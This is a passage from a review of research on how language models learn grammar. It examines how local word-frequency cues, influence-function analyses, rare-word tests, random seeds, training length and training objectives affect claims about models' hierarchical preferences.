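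For individual phrases, however, PMI hardly predicted the models' choices. It agreed with them on 53.1%, 52.2% and 54.4% of items, from the smallest model to the largest, and its correlation with Δ was slightly negative. Two unrelated predictors can agree this often by chance. For example, if PMI favoured the human order on 60% of items and a model favoured it on 76%, they would agree on 55% by chance alone. The agreement is therefore no evidence that the models relied on associations between modifiers and nouns.

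Those associations are only one part of what an n-gram model could use. Reversing two modifiers changes three bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words:

| Position | Human order | Reversed order | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the phrase | saw two | saw fluffy | None |
| Between the modifiers | two fluffy | fluffy two | Rewriting, plus the search for "those two" |
| Before the noun | fluffy dogs | two dogs | PMI |

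A bigram model's preference can be split in the same way. Let a(x, y) be the logarithm of how many times more likely y is after x than it is in general. Both orders contain the same words, so the general frequencies cancel out, leaving

Δ = [a(saw, two) − a(saw, fluffy)] + [a(two, fluffy) − a(fluffy, two)] + [a(fluffy, dogs) − a(two, dogs)]

The PMI check concerns the third bracket but doesn't measure it exactly, because the researchers calculated PMI from grammatical relations and separately for each type of modifier. Rewriting should remove most of the evidence behind the second bracket, although the same two words can still end up side by side by chance across a phrase boundary. Nothing tests the first bracket, not even the overall counts of modifiers, which ignore the preceding word.

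The first bracket could be large enough to matter. Suppose "two" is five times as likely after "saw" as it is in general, while "fluffy" is no more likely than usual. If the other brackets are zero, a bigram model will prefer the human order by a factor of 5, which gives a Δ of 1.61, more than the average for any of the transformers. For the items that came from training sentences, rewriting supplied both "saw two dogs" and "saw fluffy dogs" in the same context, but the rest of the corpus could still favour one of them.

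Training an n-gram model on the rewritten corpus would check all three pairs together. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld do not report this baseline, so the effect of local frequency remains unknown. They also do not report results for transformers trained on the original text, so it is unclear whether 76% is close to what a model of this size would achieve with direct evidence. Their results show that models can arrive at the human order without examples of it, and make modifier–noun association an unlikely reason, but do not establish a bias towards orders that reflect grouping.

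### Letting the model point to the evidence

These studies could test only the sources of evidence that researchers had thought of. Dai and colleagues instead searched the whole corpus with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a given training example were given slightly more or less weight.

The calculation begins with the behaviour of interest. For each minimal pair, let m be the log probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. The loss for the pair is

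−log [1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)]

This value is large when the model prefers the wrong sentence and close to zero when it strongly prefers the right one. It changes smoothly as the model's weights change, unlike a pass-or-fail score.

Next come two gradients, lists of numbers that describe how a loss responds to a small change in each weight. One, called q, is for the minimal pairs, and the other, g, is for the training sentence. If they point in similar directions, changing the weights to predict the training sentence better will also improve the model's choices on the pairs. The estimated influence is proportional to

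qᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. Influence depends on H because the same push moves the weights further in directions where the loss is flat. For a model with 67 million weights, like the ones in this experiment, H would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Dai and colleagues also divided each sentence's influence by a measure of its gradient's size, so that sentences with very large gradients did not dominate the ranking.

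They trained five models on 2.4 million sentences and ranked every sentence by its influence on each of the 15 phenomena that Patil and colleagues had studied. They excluded the sentences that matched the direct-evidence filter and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the models from the same starting weights. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. They used different minimal pairs for the ranking and the final test.

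Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for every phenomenon and model. The median difference was about 12 percentage points (range 3.2 to 44.4). The sentences were also fairly specific to their phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points compared with the original model, while removing those for another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3.

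A further control removed sentences that shared distinctive words with the test, as measured by BM25, a standard search-engine formula. This reduced performance much less, so shared vocabulary alone does not explain the result. Grammatical structure seems to matter more. For the 11 phenomena where a comparison was possible, the influential sentences met the filter's structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as the random ones. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was influential for a test in which "themselves" must agree with a subject that contains a relative clause.

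The accuracies themselves complicate the picture:

| What the model must get right | Full corpus | Random sentences removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "those" agrees with its noun | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Singular and plural verbs | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| "ever" is licensed by "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |
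| "ever" in questions | 31.0% | 33.0% | 3.7% |

A model that had only lost its knowledge of a construction should score about 50%, but the model that scored 6.3% almost always preferred the ungrammatical sentence. The ranking selects sentences that make the right answer more likely for any reason, so the text left after removal favours the wrong answer more than the full text did. Some of the removed sentences may have taught grammar, while others may only have made a word or phrase in the correct sentence more probable. The largest drops generally occurred where the original models were already weak, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that removal there may only have shifted preferences tied to the wording of the test sentences.

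Some of the removed sentences may also have been direct evidence. The researchers did not check a sample by hand, and they inherited the filters that depend on word lists. One sentence they present as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and its noun contains "those products", which is the construction under test. For phenomena with word-list filters, the drop partly measures the loss of direct evidence with other words.

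### How far to trust influence scores

Influence functions rely on assumptions that usually don't hold for neural networks. The formula applies to a model whose weights are at a minimum of its training loss, but researchers normally stop training before the weights reach one, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The usual corrections change what the formula estimates. The formula also estimates the effect of removing a single sentence, which may not be visible if thousands of others provide the same evidence. Even if the effect were calculated exactly, it would depend partly on the random seed.

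Sindlinger and colleagues tested the method on cases where they knew which training examples had taught the model. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on a corpus without a given property, such as reflexive pronouns. They kept the test items that only the first model got right and checked whether the ten most influential training sentences for each item had the property.

The share of the top ten that had the property depended on the phenomenon. It was up to 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", up to 51% for "which" questions and words like "anymore", and at most 30% for reflexives. For facts, such as the capital of a country, it was at most 35%. BM25, which uses only shared words, found sentences with reflexives 100% of the time. The most consistent of the three approximations tested was related to the one Dai and colleagues used.

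Many of the sentences without the property were still related to the test item, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself", so they could have been indirect evidence rather than mistakes. A ranking alone is not enough to tell useful indirect evidence from error. An experimenter also has to remove the sentences and train the model again. Dai and colleagues did this for 275 models, using about 5,700 hours of processor time.

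Retraining a language model without a group of sentences shows that they mattered, but not what the model learned from them. Training an n-gram model with and without the same 60,000 sentences would help answer that second question. If removing them lowered the n-gram model's accuracy by a similar amount to the language model's, the sentences may have supplied little more than useful word sequences.

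## Word-frequency cues that imitate a grammatical preference

A word sequence can point a model to the right answer even if it entered the training text through sentences of a quite different kind. The best-known example concerns the English questions in Chomsky's argument. Reali and Christiansen (2005), in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, asked whether children really hear too little to learn which auxiliary goes to the front. They trained a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the word before it, on 10,705 utterances that adults had addressed to children aged 13 to 21 months. None of the utterances was a yes/no question with a relative clause on its subject. The model then had to choose the more probable sentence in 100 pairs like this one:

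- Is the lady who is there eating?
- Is the lady who there is eating?

It chose the grammatical question in 96 of them. An earlier report of the work, *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument* (2003), gave 95% for a bigram model and 92% for a trigram model. Reali and Christiansen concluded that speech to children contains enough indirect evidence to distinguish grammatical questions from ungrammatical ones, and that the assumptions behind Chomsky's argument might need to be reconsidered.

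The result was puzzling because a bigram model cannot represent either of the rival rules. It does not represent phrases and predicts each word only from the one before it, so it cannot locate the main auxiliary or even the first one. Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment to find out what information the model had used. Trained on 9,643 utterances from the same recordings, their bigram model chose correctly in 87 of 100 new pairs.

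### Where the correct choices came from

Kam and colleagues worked through the individual bigrams behind each choice. Take this pair:

- Is the little boy who is crying hurt?
- Is the little boy who crying is hurt?

Both sentences contain "is the", "the little", "little boy" and "boy who", so these can't affect the comparison. Each sentence also has three bigrams that the other lacks. The model estimates the probability of word y after word x as

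P(y | x) = ½ × count(x y) / count(x) + ½ × count(y) / N

where N is the number of words in the corpus. The first term reflects how often y follows x. The second reflects how common y is overall, and it keeps pairs that never occur from having a probability of zero.

According to the counts in an earlier abstract, *Statistics vs. UG in language acquisition*, "who" occurs 47 times, and 12 of those come before "is". Half of 12/47 is 0.12766. "Is" makes up about 1.4% of all the words, which adds another 0.00718, for a total of 0.13484. The table gives all six probabilities, multiplied by 1,000. (Kam and colleagues label their figures as multiplied by 100,000, but the counts only fit 1,000, and the ratio is the same either way.)

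| Version | Bigram 1 | Bigram 2 | Bigram 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | who is: 134.84 | is crying: 0.04 | crying hurt: 0.03 |
| Ungrammatical | who crying: 0.04 | crying is: 7.18 | is hurt: 0.03 |

Neither "is crying" nor "who crying" occurs in the corpus, so each gets only the second term, which depends on "crying" alone. The two are therefore equal and cancel out. "Crying hurt" and "is hurt" cancel in the same way, which leaves

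(134.84 × 0.04 × 0.03) / (0.04 × 7.18 × 0.03) = 134.84 / 7.18 ≈ 19

The model prefers the grammatical question by about 19 to 1, only because "who is" occurs in the corpus and "crying is" does not. In Reali and Christiansen's template, every grammatical sentence contains "who is" or "that is", and no ungrammatical sentence contains either. Kam and colleagues traced 80 of the model's 87 correct choices to these two bigrams. With "that", the same formula gives smaller odds of about 3 to 1, because the word comes before "is" in only 23 of its roughly 790 uses.

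All 12 cases of "who is" were in questions such as "Who is in there?", and all 23 cases of "that is" were in statements such as "That is a rose." None of this evidence came from relative clauses, because only 19 relative clauses in the corpus had a spoken "who" or "that", and "is" never came right after either word. The model succeeded because English happens to use the same words to introduce relative clauses as it does to ask questions and point things out.

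A child could exploit this coincidence too. But Kam and colleagues point out that a child who treated all uses of "who" and "that" alike should also make other striking errors, such as "Hug the boy who is the dog barking at", because "who" in a question triggers inversion. They knew of no reports of such errors.

### Taking the cue away

To see how much depended on the shared words, Kam and colleagues relabelled the relative pronouns as "who-rel" and "that-rel" in both the corpus and the test sentences. Nothing else changed, but the share of correct choices fell from 87% to 18%. They got the same figure when they replaced the relative pronouns with "the", a word that rarely comes before "is". They also tested other kinds of question that require the same grammatical knowledge:

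| Test | Correct | Wrong | Tied | Correct if ties count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | 87% | 13% | 0% | 87% |
| Relative pronouns relabelled | 18% | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| Relative pronouns replaced by "the" | 18% | 37% | 45% | 41% |
| Relative clauses with a missing object | 35% | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| Questions with "do" | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| Dutch questions | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% | 39% |

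Part of the drop to 18% comes from 46 pairs in which the model gave both sentences exactly the same probability. Random guesses on those pairs would have raised the score to about 41%, which is still no better than chance.

The relative clause in "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" has a missing object. The word before "is" in this clause is "sister", so the question lacks the useful bigram "who is", and all six bigrams that differ between it and "Is the wagon your sister pushing is red?" cancel out. The model chose correctly in 35 of the 50 pairs of this type that it could decide, so the corpus may have contained a weaker cue, though Kam and colleagues did not identify one.

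Word frequencies can favour the wrong answer, as they do in the questions with "do". The model had to choose between "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" and "Does the boy who play the drum wants a cookie?" Neither "who plays" nor "who play" occurs in the corpus, but "play" is about 49 times as common as "plays", which favours the ungrammatical question. "Want" is about 12 times as common as "wants", which favours the grammatical question, and "want a" favours it by a further factor of 1.3. Together, these ratios favour the ungrammatical question by about 3 to 1, without taking relative clauses into account.

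Dutch forms such questions by moving the main verb itself, so no single bigram marks the right answer. The model still failed the Dutch test, even with a larger corpus of 21,557 utterances, though the test had only 40 pairs.

The failures do not rule out every explanation based on surface statistics. In *Statistical Learning of Complex Questions*, Fitz trained several learners on artificial English that included no questions with relative clauses, then had each learner put the words of such questions in order. Bigram and trigram models produced no correct questions when the relative clause had a missing object. A learner that also recorded which words tend to come earlier in a sentence, at any distance, got 71% of them right, though it too had no representation of phrases. So a network that outperforms an n-gram model may only be using a surface pattern too long for the n-gram model to detect.

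### Listing and counting the cues

The minimal pair already protects against some frequency effects. Without it, they can overwhelm grammar entirely. Kam and colleagues' bigram measure ranked "Scared you want to the doggie" above "She can hear what we're saying". Larger models have a similar difficulty: Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, found that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly unless the sentences come in matched pairs. But matching still leaves the n-grams around the altered words, and an experimenter can check these in six steps:

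1. List the n-grams that differ within each pair.
2. Count them in the text that the model learned from, and read the sentences they come from.
3. Train an n-gram model on the same text and run it on the whole test.
4. Balance each cue across the items, or reverse it.
5. Replace the test words with rare or invented ones.
6. Regress the model's preference on the strength of the cue.

The list of n-grams that differ between the two sentences is usually short. Replacing one word in the middle of a sentence changes two bigrams or three trigrams, and moving a word usually changes three bigrams. Kam and colleagues suggest looking for a marker, an n-gram that appears in most of the grammatical sentences, rarely in the ungrammatical ones, and much more often in the corpus than its competitors. Listing every position where the sentences differ helps because a check may otherwise cover only one of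 them, as the word-association check on modifier order did.

Counting shows only which cues a model could have used. A count of zero is weaker evidence that a neural network lacked a cue than that an n-gram model did, because a network can treat similar words alike. It might learn something about "who is" from "who was" even if "who is" never occurred. The count also depends on how the researchers divide the text into words. "Is crying" was missing from Kam and colleagues' corpus partly because they counted "she's" as a single word.

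### Running an n-gram model on the test

An n-gram model combines all the listed cues into one score per pair. In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested 5-gram models on minimal pairs in 33 languages for negative-context words such as "ever" and "anymore". The models averaged 63.2% accuracy, with 89.5% for Finnish and only 52.8% for Czech. The same score from a neural network would therefore be much weaker evidence of a grammatical preference in Finnish than in Czech. The multilingual neural networks in the study did worst on low-resource languages and on pairs that the 5-gram models could not solve.

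The most useful comparison is often between two groups of pairs in the same test. Suppose an n-gram model gets 150 of 200 pairs right, and a neural network gets 144 of those 150 right but 36 of the other 50. The network scores 90% overall and 72% on the other 50. The 72% is better evidence of grammatical knowledge, because local word frequency favours the wrong answer on those pairs or favours neither.

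The drop from 96% to 72% suggests that the network uses local frequency, but it could have other causes. The pairs that the n-gram model solves may be shorter or have simpler structures, which would make them easier even for a network that follows the rule. The network's agreement with the n-gram model on the solved pairs is also weak evidence, because a learner with a perfect command of English questions would have made the same choice as the bigram model in all 80 pairs where "who is" and "that is" determined that model's choice.

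If n-gram models score at chance on a test, a network that passes it must be using something other than the frequencies of short word sequences. This applies to binding (the rules for words like "himself"), where *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that 5-gram models scored below chance.

### Setting the cue against the rule

An experimenter can test whether a network depends on a cue by constructing items in which the cue favours the wrong answer. In a balanced test, as with the mirror-image pairs for "is" and "are", the cue favours the right answer in half the items and the wrong answer in the other half. The experimenter should report the two halves separately, because an overall score of 75% could come from a model that scores 75% on both, or from one that is always right when the cue favours the right answer and at chance when it favours the wrong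 one.

Reali and Christiansen's template did not allow this, since every grammatical sentence had the marker. Kam and colleagues tried choosing test sentences whose other bigrams favoured one answer or the other, but the model still scored between 83% and 93%. They had to change the corpus or the type of question to break the connection between the marker and grammaticality.

Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, built the balance into groups of four sentences. They began with two correct sentences and swapped a word between them:

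| Correct | After the swap |
|---|---|
| The cat is sleeping on the mat | The boat is sleeping on the mat |
| The boat is sailing on the sea | The cat is sailing on the sea |

A model that always gives "cat" a higher probability than "boat" will be right in the first row and wrong in the second. Sentence length and the frequency of individual words therefore can't produce a good score. Word associations still can, because "cat" may often occur near "sleeping". Such associations are harmless in a test of word meaning like this one, but they would confound a test of grammar.

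Passing a balanced test rules out only the cues that the experimenter balanced. If a model passes even when a cue favours the wrong answer, it cannot be relying on that cue alone, though the cue may still affect how strongly the model prefers the right answer.

### Rare and invented words

Another approach is to replace the familiar words in a test with ones the model has seldom or never seen. This removes most word associations, including those the experimenter hasn't thought of. *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited* (Reali, Dale and Christiansen, 2005) reports an extreme version of this in an artificial-grammar experiment. People who had learned an invented language recognised grammatical sequences even though none of their bigrams had occurred in training.

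However, rare words would not have exposed the problem with "who is", because they replace nouns, verbs and adjectives and leave "who", "that" and "is" in place. They could even have raised the bigram model's score. The model made mistakes when another bigram, such as the equivalent of "crying is", occurred in the corpus and outweighed "who is". If invented words replaced "crying" and "hurt", no bigram containing them would occur in the corpus, and "who is" would decide every pair. An experimenter who uses invented words therefore still has to check the function words around them.

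Replacing real nouns with invented ones can also leave their endings intact. A network that splits "wugs" into "wug" and "s" can recognise the plural without having seen the noun in training, so success with invented nouns may mean that it makes the verb agree with a nearby "s".

Language models scored substantially lower on rare words in LongTail-Swap. Algayres and colleagues built one test from the BabyLM Challenge's 10-million-word corpus and another from its 100-million-word corpus, and grouped the test words by how often they occurred, from never to more than 512 times. A large language model wrote the sentences. To check that a word's meaning was learnable, the researchers replaced the word with the invented word "blick", showed the large model one training sentence containing "blick", and asked which of two new sentences used it correctly.

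They tested eight designs of language model, each trained on both corpora. The table shows how far average accuracy fell between the most and least frequent words, in percentage points:

| What the model had to get right | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Word form, such as "sleep" or "sleeping" | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Agreement | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| Average | 20.8 | 16.3 |

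Accuracy on agreement depended least on word frequency and did not fall steadily from one frequency group to the next. Tests that use only common words can also hide differences between models. After training on 100 million words, the gap between the best and worst model was 2.1 times as large for the rarest words as for the most common ones, and on word meaning it was 3.8 times as large.

In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) found a much smaller effect in larger models. They regenerated all 67 types of minimal pair in BLiMP with common, rare and very rare words, 1,000 pairs of each, while keeping the sentence templates and function words fixed. The very rare words occur roughly 2 to 16 times in 100 million words of English. Seven pretrained models without instruction training were only 0.6 to 2.6 points less accurate on these words than on common ones.

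White and Arase also took pairs of words that were neighbouring or grammatically linked in their sentences, such as a verb and its object, and checked how many occur in a large collection of American English. The share of pairs missing from the collection rose from 17.7% with common words to 86.3% with very rare ones, but average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Associations between particular content words therefore explain little of these models' overall performance on BLiMP.

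This does not contradict the results of LongTail-Swap, because "rare" means something different in the two tests. Even the rarest words in FreqBLiMP would appear about 16,000 times in a trillion words of training text with ordinary word frequencies, while the rarest in LongTail-Swap appeared in the training data once or not at all.

The small average in FreqBLiMP also hides some large changes:

| What the model must get right | Accuracy with common words | Change with very rare words |
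|---|---|---|
| Which verbs form a passive ("lugged by", not "lolled by") | 79.9% | −14.1 |
| Which noun "himself" or "herself" can refer to | 65.3% | −9.9 |
| "Himself" or "herself" matches the noun's gender | 97.4% | −7.5 |
| A verb agrees with its subject across a relative clause | 65.5% | +9.1 |

The tests with large drops require knowledge of particular words, such as whether "loll" can take an object. A model can't derive these facts from a general rule, so a drop on these tests doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the rule. Agreement relies on visible endings, and White and Arase suggest that common words sometimes make agreement harder by introducing misleading associations.

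People had trouble with some of the same items. White and Arase showed 720 pairs to three native speakers. For the types of pairs on which models' performance had declined, the speakers' correct choices fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones, and the share of pairs they could not decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%. When the researchers prompted models to judge whether each sentence was grammatical, accuracy on these items fell by 6.7 points. The drop was only 4.2 points when they kept just the items for which at least two speakers had chosen the intended answer, so some of the apparent frequency effect came from bad test items.

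The scoring method sometimes mattered more than word frequency. An instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 scored 58.9% when White and Arase compared sentence probabilities, but 88.3% when they asked it about each sentence. A low score on probability comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a model trained for conversation lacks the grammatical knowledge.

Regenerating sentences from the same templates is also safer than sorting existing ones. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) divided items from three existing test collections by the average frequency of their content words. GPT-2 XL got 89% of the relative-clause items right when the words were common and 41% when they were rare. But the two groups contain different sentences, so differences in length or difficulty may explain part of the gap.

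### Matching test words to each training corpus

A word that is common in one corpus may be rare in another, so a comparison between models trained on different text can end up measuring differences in vocabulary rather than grammar. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on speech to children from the CHILDES database with models trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia text. "Daddy" occurs 7,028 times in the English CHILDES text and 5 times in the Wikipedia text, while "president" occurs 49 times in CHILDES and 1,473 times in Wikipedia.

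The two models ranked in opposite orders on existing tests. The English CHILDES model scored 76% on the Zorro test set, against 69% for the Wikipedia model. It was helped by items about questions, which make up 40% of the child-directed text. The Wikipedia model scored 71% on CLAMS, a test of subject–verb agreement, against 60% for the CHILDES model.

Padovani and colleagues therefore wrote a new version, FIT-CLAMS. They kept only words that occurred in both corpora, sorted the nouns and verbs into ten frequency bands for each corpus, and picked one noun and one verb from every band. This gave them one test set based on the frequencies in CHILDES and another based on those in Wikipedia. They ran every model on both:

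| Training text | Source of test-word frequencies | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | CHILDES | 63% | 78% | 73% |
| CHILDES | Wikipedia | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Wikipedia | CHILDES | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 75% | 88% | 82% |

The French results show why both sets are necessary. The Wikipedia model leads by 21 points on test words chosen for Wikipedia, by 8 on words chosen for CHILDES, and by 10 when each model is tested on words chosen for its own corpus. Testing with only the Wikipedia set would therefore have given a difference about twice as large as the matched one. But the Wikipedia models lead in every comparison, so word frequency does not explain their advantage.

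The same problem affects tests of meaning. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) reports that models scored well on minimal pairs about verb meaning only when the pairs came from the same kind of text as the training data.

Matching frequencies doesn't ensure that two models learn a word equally well, though. In LongTail-Swap, models trained on 100 million words did better on the rarest words than models trained on 10 million, even when the words had occurred equally often in each corpus. The models trained on the larger corpus had presumably learned more about the contexts those words appeared in. And a researcher who can't search a model's training text has to rely on general frequency estimates, as White and Arase did, and those estimates may be wrong for that model.

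FIT-CLAMS also keeps the verb constant and changes the subject. Its pairs look like this:

- the farmer next to the guards arrives
- the farmers next to the guards arrives

Padovani and colleagues compared only the probability of "arrives" in the two sentences, so the verb's general frequency cancels out. For this pair, the design also removes every cue shorter than six words. A 5-gram model gives the verb the same probability in both sentences because the preceding four words are "next to the guards" in each. Short cues remain in the simplest items, such as "the resident awaits", where the noun is right next to the verb.

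### Relating preference to the strength of the cue

Regression uses the size of each preference as well as its direction. In FIT-CLAMS, the preference for a pair is

Δ = log P(verb | correct subject) − log P(verb | wrong subject)

Padovani and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted Δ from the log frequencies of the verb, the correct noun form and the wrong noun form. They expected better models to have a lower R², the share of the variation in Δ that these frequencies accounted for, and found a correlation of −0.34 between R² and accuracy (p = 0.10). This is weak evidence. The data points were also not independent, because they included both individual training runs and the average of each set of three, and each language had at most ten nouns and ten verbs.

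A high R² does not show that a model lacks the rule. The model could prefer the correct verb in every pair, but more strongly when the words are common. A low R² does not rule out frequency cues either, because the regression included only single words. It would have missed the effect of "who is", which came from the two words together.

It is more informative to use the n-gram model's own preference as the predictor. Let x be the n-gram model's log probability for the grammatical sentence minus that for the ungrammatical one, and fit

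Δ = α + βx

Here β measures how much the network's preference changes with the cue, and α estimates its preference when the cue is neutral. If α is 2 and β is 0.5, the network will typically prefer the grammatical sentence as long as the cue is above −4. If α is close to zero, the network's choices generally match the cue, although another property correlated with the cue could be responsible.

The estimate of α is reliable only if the items cover a wide enough range of x. Nearly all of Reali and Christiansen's pairs had a positive x, because the marker was always in the grammatical sentence. A regression on those pairs would have to extrapolate to the neutral point, and it could not replace test items in which the cue is absent or favours the wrong answer.

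## Varying one factor at a time to find the source of a preference

A balanced test can show that a model prefers the hierarchical rule even when word frequency doesn't favor that rule, but not where the preference came from. The source could be the architecture, the training objective, earlier training or the random starting weights. It could also be evidence in the training data that the experimenter overlooked. To find the source, the experimenter changes one factor, holds the rest fixed and repeats the test.

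Changing only one factor is often difficult. A deeper network usually has more parameters, a simpler kind of text has shorter sentences, and a new training objective may need a different network. Research on transformers and English questions had this problem. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* reported a preference for surface rules and later work reported a preference for hierarchical ones, but the experiments differed in depth, training length and objective.

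### Random seeds and what an average hides

Every comparison needs several random seeds, as the question-forming networks of McCoy and colleagues showed. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes three apparent findings from single runs of very small networks: a limit on what they could learn, an effect of the number of processor threads, and an effect of using a graphics processor. When the researchers did many runs per condition, all three turned out to be differences between seeds.

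Chance variation between runs can easily look like an effect of the factor being varied. Suppose 60% of runs end up with the hierarchical rule and 40% with the surface rule, whatever the experimenter changes. With one run per condition, two conditions will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). With five runs per condition, the shares of hierarchical runs will still differ by at least 40 percentage points about a third of the time. With 50 runs per condition, a gap that large will almost never occur by chance.

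An average can hide a split between runs, as with the two clusters of transformers that Li and colleagues found. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained the same transformer design five times on McCoy and colleagues' question task. The average score on disambiguating questions was 60%, but three of the five runs were perfect, so the other two must have scored about 0%, presumably because they moved the first auxiliary.

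A single run can also change its behaviour during training. *Sometimes I am a Tree* measured this with total variation, the average change in accuracy from one saved copy of the network to the next:

TV = (1/T) × Σₜ |Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁|

Here Aₜ is the accuracy on disambiguating sentences at checkpoint t, and T is the number of checkpoints. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, so a run of 300,000 steps had 150 checkpoints. If accuracy rises steadily from 0% to 100%, total variation is 100/150, or about 0.7 points. If accuracy swings by 20 points between consecutive checkpoints, total variation is 20 points, even if the run finishes at 100%.

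The researchers trained 50 networks on each of five mixtures of question data. Every stable run finished at about 100% or 0%, so an intermediate score usually came from a network that had not settled on a rule. Experimenters can show such patterns by plotting every run and by reporting the share of runs that score above 95% and the share below 5%.

### A preference that changes after the training score levels off

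Stopping training at a different point can reverse a result as easily as changing the seed can. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on the question and tense tasks for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds for each of five depths. When accuracy on ordinary held-back sentences levelled off early in training, models of the best depth averaged under 40% on disambiguating questions and under 50% on disambiguating tense items. By the end of training, these averages had risen to nearly 90% and 80%. Murty and colleagues called this structural grokking, after "grokking", which is when a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

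Experimenters usually stop training when accuracy on held-back examples stops improving. That signal is useless here, because every rival rule gets the held-back examples right. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, all the runs on the original question data scored 0% on disambiguating questions when the training loss levelled off. Many later improved, often with large swings. Stopping when the loss levelled off would therefore have suggested that every run preferred the surface rule, though later results were divided.

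Picking the checkpoint with the highest score on disambiguating sentences would select for the hierarchical rule. *How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) instead reports the average over all checkpoints. Researchers can also fix the number of training steps in advance and publish the whole curve.

Murty and colleagues also found that depth mattered. They counted the seeds whose accuracy eventually passed 80%, and found the most among networks of intermediate depth and few or none among the shallowest and deepest. But a seed counts even if its accuracy passes 80% once and then falls back, so this measure may overstate how many networks settled on the hierarchical rule.

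### Changing what the model has to predict

Murty and colleagues attributed the earlier reports of surface rules to early stopping and unsuitable depths. Those experiments had also used a different training objective, however. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives, which for the question task were:

| Objective | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | Every word of the statement and the question |
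| Prefix language modelling | Every word of the question |
| Sequence-to-sequence | Every word of the question, with a separate encoder for the statement |
| Classification | Which auxiliary begins the question |
| Cloze completion | The auxiliary, if any, in each place where one could go |

The experiments used five seeds per condition and up to five tasks: English questions, German questions, passives, tense reinflection and a simpler agreement task. Only language modelling led to high scores on all of them, with averages of about 75% on English questions and tense reinflection. Sequence-to-sequence networks trained for just as long still did poorly on questions, so early stopping cannot fully explain the earlier results. A GRU also learned to follow the hierarchical rule on questions when trained as a language model, but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective, which shows that the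 effect was not specific to transformers.

The comparison with sequence-to-sequence training changes the architecture as well as the objective. The transformers for that objective had 25 million parameters, against 18 million for the question-task language models. Prefix language modelling gives a cleaner comparison if the network reads the statement strictly from left to right, because then only the loss differs:

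loss = −Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

The sentence "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question contain 21 tokens, counting punctuation and the code word. Language modelling sums the loss over all 21, and prefix language modelling sums it over only the last 10.

This comparison is cleaner, but its result is the least clear. The 60% average with three perfect runs came from a 12-layer prefix model, and the ordinary language models averaged 76%. With five runs each, that gap could easily be chance. On German questions and passives, some prefix models did as well as the language models. The evidence that the objective matters is stronger for classification and cloze completion, which produced no perfect runs.

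Changing only the loss may still affect more than the model's bias, because the loss determines which words serve as evidence. The copying examples, such as "my zebras by the yak do read", contain the evidence about agreement that McCoy and colleagues pointed out. A language model can learn from this evidence because it has to predict "do" when it first reads the statement. A prefix model only has to produce "do" in the copy, where it can take the word from the input. The question examples are equally ambiguous for both models, but the language model gets more evidence, though indirect, for a hierarchical grammar. Changing the loss may therefore have changed the likelihood ratio in the odds formula as well as the prior.

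### Two rules inside one network

Ahuja and colleagues also looked for the rival rules inside partly trained language models. They pruned the models by switching off some of the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier words, without changing any weights. After 15,000 training steps, one model scored 30% on disambiguating questions. When they used 100 such questions to choose which heads to keep, the score rose to 100%. When they instead kept heads that did badly on those questions but well on the training data, the score fell to 0%, while accuracy on ordinary held-back questions stayed at 100%.

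Both sets of heads remained detectable through most of training, even as the whole network moved towards the hierarchical rule. Pruning failed on networks with random weights, so it did not create the rules. After the researchers added 10,000 disambiguating examples to the training data, they could no longer find a set of heads that followed the surface rule in any of the 128 combinations of settings they tried.

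Ambiguous data can therefore leave a network able to follow either rule. That may help explain why accuracy swings during training, since a small change in the balance between the two could change the output. This account is incomplete, though, because networks with one attention head per layer averaged about 70% on disambiguating questions, but pruning generally found neither rule in them.

### A Bayesian explanation and its limits

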